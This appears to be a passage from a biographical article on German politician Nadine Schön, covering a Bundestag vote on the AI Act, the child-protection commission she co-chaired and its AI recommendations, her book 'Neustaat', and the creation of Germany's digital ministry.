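The SPD, the Greens, the FDP and the Left voted against the motion, the CDU/CSU voted for it and the AfD abstained. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) shows that the committees for economic affairs, research and EU affairs split the same way that day. The digital committee recommended that the plenary reject the motion.

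The two sides were closer than the vote suggests. Reinhard Brandl of the CSU, who presented the motion, noted press reports that the government had joined France in resisting stricter rules for foundation models. Anna Christmann, by then the economics ministry's commissioner for start-ups, confirmed that the government wanted to regulate mainly the use of the models and require little more than transparency from their developers. The final Act gave the CDU/CSU some of what it wanted. It has no environmental criterion for high risk and puts the heaviest duties only on the most powerful models. But it kept the copyright duties, the entry on job advertisements and a narrower version of the fundamental-rights assessment.

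None of this is evidence of Schön's own views. Merz and Alexander Dobrindt signed the motion for the whole group, Kemmer was its rapporteur on the committee, and Brandl argued for it there. Schön was one of nine CDU/CSU substitutes on the committee and did not speak on the motion.

### The child protection commission

In September 2025 Karin Prien (CDU), the federal minister for education and family affairs, appointed a commission on protecting children and young people in the digital world, as planned in the coalition agreement. Schön chaired it with Olaf Köller, an educational researcher from Kiel. She told the *Rheinische Post* that the first meeting, on 30 September, would cover introductions and procedure and that the commission wanted to move quickly after that, according to osna.fm's *Germany Launches Digital Child Protection Expert Panel*.

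The commission's 18 members worked in three groups and published a review of the evidence, the *Bestandsaufnahme* (2026), in April. AI was one of four topics, alongside online protection, health and media literacy, according to a presentation by the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. On 24 June 2026 the commission presented 56 recommendations.

In its English summary, *Strengthening Development, Taking Responsibility* (2026), the commission says protection should go together with empowerment and participation. It opposes passing structural risks down to children or parents, and holds companies responsible for risks that lie in the design of their products. It wants to ban endless feeds, autoplay and personalised advertising on minors' social media accounts. It also says pupils up to grade 7 should not use their phones privately at school.

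The commission offers two options on the most disputed question, a minimum age for social media. One is a legal limit of 13 with graded protection up to 18. The other sets no general limit but restricts particular services or functions, such as live streams, according to their risk. Under either option, the commission says Germany should act through the EU rather than alone. It considers a uniform limit of 15 or 16 too crude because it would treat very different services alike and encourage children to get round it.

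### Companions, deepfakes and talking toys

The commission goes into more detail on AI in the full texts of its recommendations, *Entwicklung stärken, Verantwortung übernehmen* (2026), published in August. Its most urgent demand concerns AI companions, chatbots designed to create emotional closeness through constant personal conversation. The commission fears dependence and excessive use and refers to deaths that have already occurred. It wants a legal minimum age of 13, preferably through the AI Act or the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. Providers would have to check ages reliably, guard against emotional dependence and make clear that the user is not in a human relationship. This last duty goes further than the AI Act's general rule that people must know they are talking to a machine.

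The commission admits that the evidence is incomplete and bases the age limit on the precautionary principle. It also sees benefits in safe companions, including advice and help. The limit has two weaknesses. First, the commission notes that children can turn an ordinary chatbot into a companion by changing its settings, so the law would have to cover far more than products sold as companions. Second, the limit of 13 is low and would not have barred Sewell Setzer, 14, or Adam Raine, 16, two American teenagers whose deaths led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. The duties on providers therefore matter more than the age limit.

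On sexual deepfakes, the commission cites the American reporting centre NCMEC, which received 4,700 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2023 and more than 1.3 million in 2025. The commission attributes the rise to people with little technical knowledge now being able to produce realistic images in bulk. That is plausible, though part of such a rise can also come from companies searching more thoroughly. The commission asks the Bundestag to quickly pass the justice ministry's draft law against digital violence. It also wants the government to support the European Parliament's proposal to amend the AI Act to ban "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs.

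Other recommendations address gaps in German law and in the market. Since 2021, age ratings have taken account of risky functions such as purchases and contact with strangers, but the statutory lists do not mention chatbots or image generators. It is also unclear whether the law covers content that a system generates only at a user's request. The commission wants to add both to the law. It also proposes a "child-safe AI" seal for talking dolls and cuddly toys, which can send a child's confidences to a company's servers. The agency that would run the scheme has no staff for it, and the commission concedes that dealers could undercut certified toys with uncertified ones.

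The first reactions were mostly positive. The Bundesjugendring's *Expert Commission on the Protection of Children and Young People* (2026) welcomed proposals that went beyond a debate on bans. Bitkom (2026) said they were right on many points and praised the risk-based option for social media. The AGJ, the umbrella association for child and youth welfare, was more critical and saw a conceptual gap where digital media overlap with protecting endangered children.

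In April, before the recommendations came out, Prien said the problem was much larger than phone or social media bans and needed an overall strategy. The commission also calls for an overall strategy, beginning with an immediate action plan that runs until the end of 2026. Prien can do little about platforms and chatbots on her own, since the EU is mainly responsible for the rules that govern them.

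### Compared with what she said in 2018

In 2018 Schön told the Bundestag that politicians should set conditions and leave companies to organise their own work. The same year she wrote that AI is only a tool and that the evil lies with its users, giving as one example an app that puts strangers' faces into videos. Eight years later the commission she co-chaired wanted to outlaw a whole class of such apps and dictate design features to providers. It also sees the danger of a companion chatbot in what the provider built it to do, so it does not treat the chatbot as a neutral tool.

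Schön may not have changed her mind. The recommendations are the joint work of 18 people and do not show which proposals she argued for. They also concern children, whom German law has long protected more strictly than adults, and family policy had been half of her portfolio as deputy group leader. Supporting light rules for machine builders is compatible with supporting strict ones for companies that sell AI companions to children.

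The commission's proposals on education are close to what Schön had written herself. In her essay, she wanted people to learn the basics of AI from kindergarten on. The commission proposes an "AI Seahorse" for primary schools, a compulsory certificate on the opportunities and risks of AI. It is named after the badge German children get for their first 25 metres of swimming.

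## The book "Neustaat" and the campaign for a digital ministry

In early 2019, while the AI commission was still at work, Schön and Thomas Heilmann turned to the broader question of why the German state was so slow. Heilmann had run the advertising agency Scholz & Friends and served as Berlin's senator for justice before he entered the Bundestag in 2017. The two worked in a project group called "Zukunft und Innovation" (Future and Innovation), one of several that the CDU/CSU group had set up as an experiment alongside its usual working groups. They talked to practitioners from the administration and recruited colleagues as contributors. They were still writing when the pandemic began, and they finished from home by video conference.

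*Neustaat* came out in the summer of 2020. On its cover, Heilmann and Schön (2020) announced that politics and the state had to change, and that 64 members of parliament and experts were starting with themselves, with 103 proposals. Ralph Brinkhaus, who led the CDU/CSU group, wrote the foreword. He thanked the two as the main authors and picked out some of the bolder ideas, including a euro based on blockchain technology and auditors for the data economy. He recommended the book without committing his group to it, writing that some proposals would probably find a majority already, while others would provoke opposition.

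### The complexity trap

In the first chapter, Heilmann and Schön argue that Germany is caught in a "Komplexitätsfalle" (complexity trap). Most rules were well intended, but officials can hardly reconcile their combined demands.

The best example in "Neustaat" is the main customs office in Itzehoe, a town north-west of Hamburg. The federal government recognised in December 2014 that the office needed an extension for desks and storage, and planned to finish it in January 2025. Nobody opposed the project, it did not affect nature conservation and the site was easy to build on. "Neustaat" attributes the ten years to the number of bodies involved and the handovers between them.

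The other example is weaker evidence. German workplace rules protect pregnant women from anything that could harm the amniotic fluid, and the army's procurement officials applied them to the inside of the Puma armoured vehicle. "Neustaat" says this added millions to the development costs, but also that the officials misread the rule and did not use the discretion they had. If so, repealing rules would not have helped much, and the remedy is officials who dare to use their judgement.

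Heilmann and Schön blame politics rather than the civil service, arguing that it gives officials outdated tools. One is the "Mitzeichnung", which requires every unit concerned to sign off a draft. It became compulsory in the early nineteenth century to end the chaos among Prussian authorities, but they now see it as a corset. They also warn that the state is running out of people, because about 45,000 federal employees were 60 or older. In their view, the state has to change more in the next ten years than in the previous 70, and politicians have to change first.

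That last point is the closest the book's opening comes to answering the obvious objection that the authors' own party had led the government since 2005. Throughout that time, CDU and CSU ministers had run both the defence ministry, which bought the Puma, and the interior ministry, which was responsible for modernising the federal administration. The admission is honest but incomplete, because "we politicians" spreads the blame over every party and the chapter doesn't describe what CDU/CSU ministers had tried or why it had failed.

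Searches found no published review of the book. The closest thing to a rebuttal of its diagnosis is a more recent essay by Stefan Kühl on the traps of criticising bureaucracy, which is not about the book. It appears in *Staatsreform* (Reuschenbach, Gaschke and colleagues, 2026), an issue of a journal published by the Federal Agency for Civic Education. Kühl argues that anyone who wants equality before the law has to accept bureaucratic rules. This is a fair warning about funny examples. The book also cites a Hamburg district office that barred a stork from its nest for lack of a building application. That decision was absurd, but an office that waives applications whenever they seem silly will soon be treating neighbours differently. Kühl's argument does not, however, justify taking ten years over an office extension.

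### From 103 proposals to 40 measures

"Neustaat" argues that Germany underestimates five trends: digitalisation, new international competition, climate change, the need to prepare for pandemics, and changes in society. It proposes a "learning state" in response. Ten chapters set new tasks for politics, on subjects including pensions, start-ups and the climate. Another eight deal with how the state itself works.

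The CDU/CSU group took up the book within months. In a resolution of 2 September 2020, *Jetzt. Zukunft. Wohlstand und Sicherheit auch morgen*, its executive credited almost 30 of the group's members with helping to write "Neustaat". The executive promised that a project group would work with practitioners to carry out three projects within twelve months. The resolution does not name the projects, so it is hard to tell whether anyone finished them.

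On 8 June 2021, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion adopted *Neustaat*, a position paper with 40 measures that shares the book's title. It deals mostly with the administration and civil protection and leaves out blockchain and pensions. The table lists some of its measures next to the book's chapters on the same subjects.

| Subject | Chapter title in the book (translated) | Measures of the CDU/CSU group in 2021 |
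|---|---|---|
| Administration | "New processes"; "New service" | One application should be enough even if several authorities have to approve it; smaller ministries |
| Lawmaking | "New laws" | A check of whether a law can work digitally; one Bundestag week a year for reviewing existing laws, with no new ones |
| Staff | "New skills" | More training places and new forms of pay for IT specialists; separate careers for experts and managers |
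| Procurement | No chapter of its own | Making the simpler pandemic rules permanent; allowing a bidder's status as an innovative new firm to count |
| Data | "Data for all instead of data for the octopuses" | Open government data; giving up data minimisation as a principle |
| AI | "Without AI we'll be knocked out" | Chatbots for citizens; help with applications and objections; forecasts of what authorities need to buy |

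The measure on data goes further than Schön did in 2018, when she wanted to review the GDPR but insisted that the level of protection must not fall. The group wanted to replace data minimisation with "data sovereignty" and "data care", which it did not define. This was the whole group's position, although Schön was its deputy leader for digital policy at the time.

The CDU/CSU group wanted bolder use of AI in government, which one of the AI commission's project groups had examined. It suggested that the patent office go first and said that AI should always assist decisions and never replace them. Yet it also wanted AI applications to check stocks, predict demand and place the orders. This shows how quickly assistance becomes a decision, which hardly matters for printer paper but matters much more for an objection to a refused benefit.

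The position paper is good evidence that the book influenced at least its authors' own parliamentary group. That was the easiest kind of influence to have, because Schön sat on the group's executive and so, according to the Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the state* (2021), a report on a discussion with Heilmann, did he.

### One proposal in detail: common data standards

During the pandemic, laboratories tested samples, local health offices traced contacts and the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, added up the cases. They often could not exchange data electronically. The CDU/CSU group wrote in its paper that health offices had recorded data by hand and faxed lists. Heilmann and Schön noted that the institute had lagged behind a private American university in counting infections.

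A common standard sets how every program records a test result, such as the order of the date, the postcode and the type of test. Connecting 20 programs directly to one another takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 connections. With a common format, each program needs only one translation, or 20 in total. Adding another program then requires one more translation instead of 20 more connections.

The group thought that standards mattered more than the product and did not want to force one product on everybody. It had drawn this lesson from the dispute over SORMAS, an epidemic-management program that the federal government wanted health offices to use. It wanted authorities to make more use of existing standards and to define new ones where they were missing, by majority vote if necessary. At the Forum New Economy's discussion in September 2021, Heilmann also argued for uniform federal standards and said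 that SORMAS had shown the need for clearer decision-making. The economist Henning Vöpel, who debated with him, called the data situation in the pandemic catastrophic. Vöpel thought that growing market failures called for a larger role for the state, while Heilmann thought that the EU could already regulate monopolies such as digital platforms if it had the political will.

The federal government and the sixteen states would have to agree on the standards and on who may impose them. The group wanted to expand FITKO, a small body through which the federal and state governments cooperate on IT, into a real coordinating office. Health offices and software companies would then have to convert their systems.

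The main obstacle is that a state could lose the vote and still have to pay for the conversion. The paper contains no estimate of these costs and no rule for sharing them. It also calls for "less cooperative federalism" and more competition between the states, which is hard to combine with a standard they all have to share. The group could have argued that states compete better on a common technical basis, as companies do, but it did not. The proposal is sound, but the harder part, persuading sixteen governments to accept majority decisions, was still to be done.

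### Does Germany need a digital ministry?

The book's last chapter on how the state works calls for a digital ministry, "completely rethought" and built from scratch. Negotiators had already discussed an "internet ministry" with its own staff and budget after the 2013 election, according to the Berlin think tank interface. Schön was in the working group on digital policy in those talks, but searches found no statement from her on such a ministry, then or later, apart from the book, so it is unknown whether she changed her mind.

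In 2018 the coalition settled for a minister of state for digital affairs in the Chancellery, Dorothee Bär, rather than a digital ministry. Bitkom (2018) welcomed the post but wanted it to have all the rights and resources it needed. The CDU's own foundation, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, complained in *Digitale Zukunft gestalten* that the minister of state had lacked a budget and sufficient staff. The FDP made a digital ministry a central demand in October 2019. Heumann (2021), in *Scheinlösung Digitalministerium*, reports that the CDU had long been sceptical of the idea but came to support it, with Friedrich Merz, Armin Laschet and Norbert Röttgen all in favour when they competed for the party leadership. The book appeared during this shift and may have followed it as much as caused it.

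The argument for a digital ministry is mainly about who is in charge. *Digitalministerium* (Egle, 2021) describes three ministries, for economic affairs, the interior and transport, competing to be the "real" digital ministry, alongside several coordinating committees. A single ministry could decide faster and give digital policy more influence in the cabinet. According to a Bundestag printed paper on the new ministry's powers, Germany also repeatedly abstained on important digital laws in Brussels because its ministries could not agree.

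Egle had worked in Bavaria's digital ministry but advised against creating a federal one. He expected it to be too weak, because no party in coalition talks lets its own ministries lose money and posts to a partner's. He also thought its powers would remain contested, for example over whether the transport minister or the digital minister should be responsible for the road equipment that self-driving cars need. And a new ministry that recruited properly would not be fully working until halfway through the four-year term. Egle preferred a much stronger minister of state in the Chancellery and a chief digital officer in every ministry. He added that modernising public services is mainly a job for the states and municipalities, so a federal ministry could address only part of the problem.

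Heumann rejected the book's proposal that had attracted the most attention, a new digital ministry. He argued that it would work under the same rules of procedure as the other ministries and might take their most innovative people. But he agreed with much of Heilmann and Schön's criticism of the state, and wanted it to become a learning organisation, escape the "complexity trap" and hire more outside experts. These ideas, and some of the wording, also appear in the book, which he cited in a footnote as a sign that politicians were beginning to see the problem.

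In its position paper the CDU/CSU group wanted both a Chancellery that remained the driving force and a powerful ministry, with suitable funds and staff, to support it. It also called for a "Ressortprinzip 2.0". The Ressortprinzip is the rule in Article 65 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, that each minister runs his or her ministry independently. The group wanted to keep clear responsibilities but allow the government to push through reforms in a few jointly chosen areas. Changing how this principle works is the right place to start, because a digital minister who cannot overrule colleagues depends on their cooperation. But the group did not explain who would overrule whom, or whether that would require amending the constitution.

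### From the 2021 election to the ministry of 2025

The CDU/CSU went into the 2021 election promising a federal ministry for digitalisation. Its programme described the state as too analogue, too bureaucratic and too slow, much as the book had. The CDU/CSU lost, and the SPD, the Greens and the FDP formed a government without a separate digital ministry. The ministry for transport and digital infrastructure became the ministry for digital affairs and transport. Its new tasks included telecommunications, previously handled by the economics ministry, and practical digital projects from the Chancellery, while start-ups stayed with the economics ministry (CDU/CSU-Fraktion, 2022).

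In the Bundesregierung's podcast *Aus Regierungskreisen* (2022), the ministry's state secretary Stefan Schnorr defended the wide spread of the remaining tasks, saying it was necessary because digitalisation concerned every minister's daily work. The results did not help his case, as the government had carried out only 28 percent of the projects in its digital strategy by the end of 2024, according to Bitkom's *Für ein echtes Digitalministerium* (2024). That does not prove that a separate ministry would have done better, since the coalition had also broken up over other matters by then.

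In opposition, the CDU/CSU group's inner executive demanded in *Bereit für Verantwortung* (CDU/CSU-Fraktion, 2024) that the government judge programmes by whether they reach defined goals and no longer by how much money they spend. The 2021 paper had already included a call for goals and key figures. The CDU then campaigned for a digital ministry again, and its election victory in February 2025 made one likely, as Kroet (2025) reported in *German centre-right win heralds likely digital ministry*.

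The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation began work in May 2025 under Karsten Wildberger, who had run the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn. Its name combines the book's two main concerns, but there is no evidence that the book led to its creation. Industry associations and the FDP had demanded a ministry for years, and Schön and Heilmann had both left the Bundestag by the time it opened. A newer project, the Initiative für einen handlungsfähigen Staat, had also put state reform back on the agenda. Its *Zwischenbericht* (2025) presented proposals that four authors, under the patronage of the federal president, had discussed with about 50 experts. Parts of the initiative's recommendations were included in the coalition agreement, according to the editorial that introduces the essays by Reuschenbach and colleagues. There is no comparable evidence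 of the book's influence after 2021.

The ministry's powers partly meet the demands of 2021. It has its own budget, responsibility for digital infrastructure and a number of subordinate agencies, all of which Bitkom (2025) praised. This partly addresses Egle's fear that a new ministry would be too weak. The Chancellery, however, became less of a driving force. According to heise online's *Digital Minister wants to make Germany the "driving force of Europe"*, the department that had coordinated digital policy there moved to the new ministry. The outlet considered this a downgrade because every ministry has a counterpart in the Chancellery that keeps government policy consistent. Merz also built the ministry largely from existing departments, not on the greenfield site of the book's chapter title. His organisational decree could not change the independence that the constitution gives every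 other minister.

Wildberger's tasks include a citizen's account, linked public registers and "Digital Only" services, according to heise online's *Government formation*. He also has to cut red tape. He told the Financial Times in *Germany's new deregulation chief vows to be more subtle than Elon Musk* that a professional toolkit contains more than a chainsaw and a sledgehammer. Brinkhaus, who had written the book's foreword, was by then the CDU/CSU group's spokesman on digitalisation and state modernisation. In the Börsen-Zeitung's *Europe and Germany need to work on their digital and technological sovereignty*, he said that the state was clearly not resilient enough and blamed complicated rules and long planning procedures, which the book had criticised five years earlier.

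It is early to judge the results. The most visible project, a digital wallet for dealing with the authorities, is due only in 2027 (van den Berg, 2025, *Nieuw ministerie moet digitalisering aanpakken*). Ten months after the ministry opened, Matthias Diermeier and Knut Bergmann reported in the March 2026 issue on state reform that around 80 percent of German companies complained of growing bureaucracy. Some of that burden comes from the EU and from laws passed before 2025, and companies tend to complain about bureaucracy anyway.
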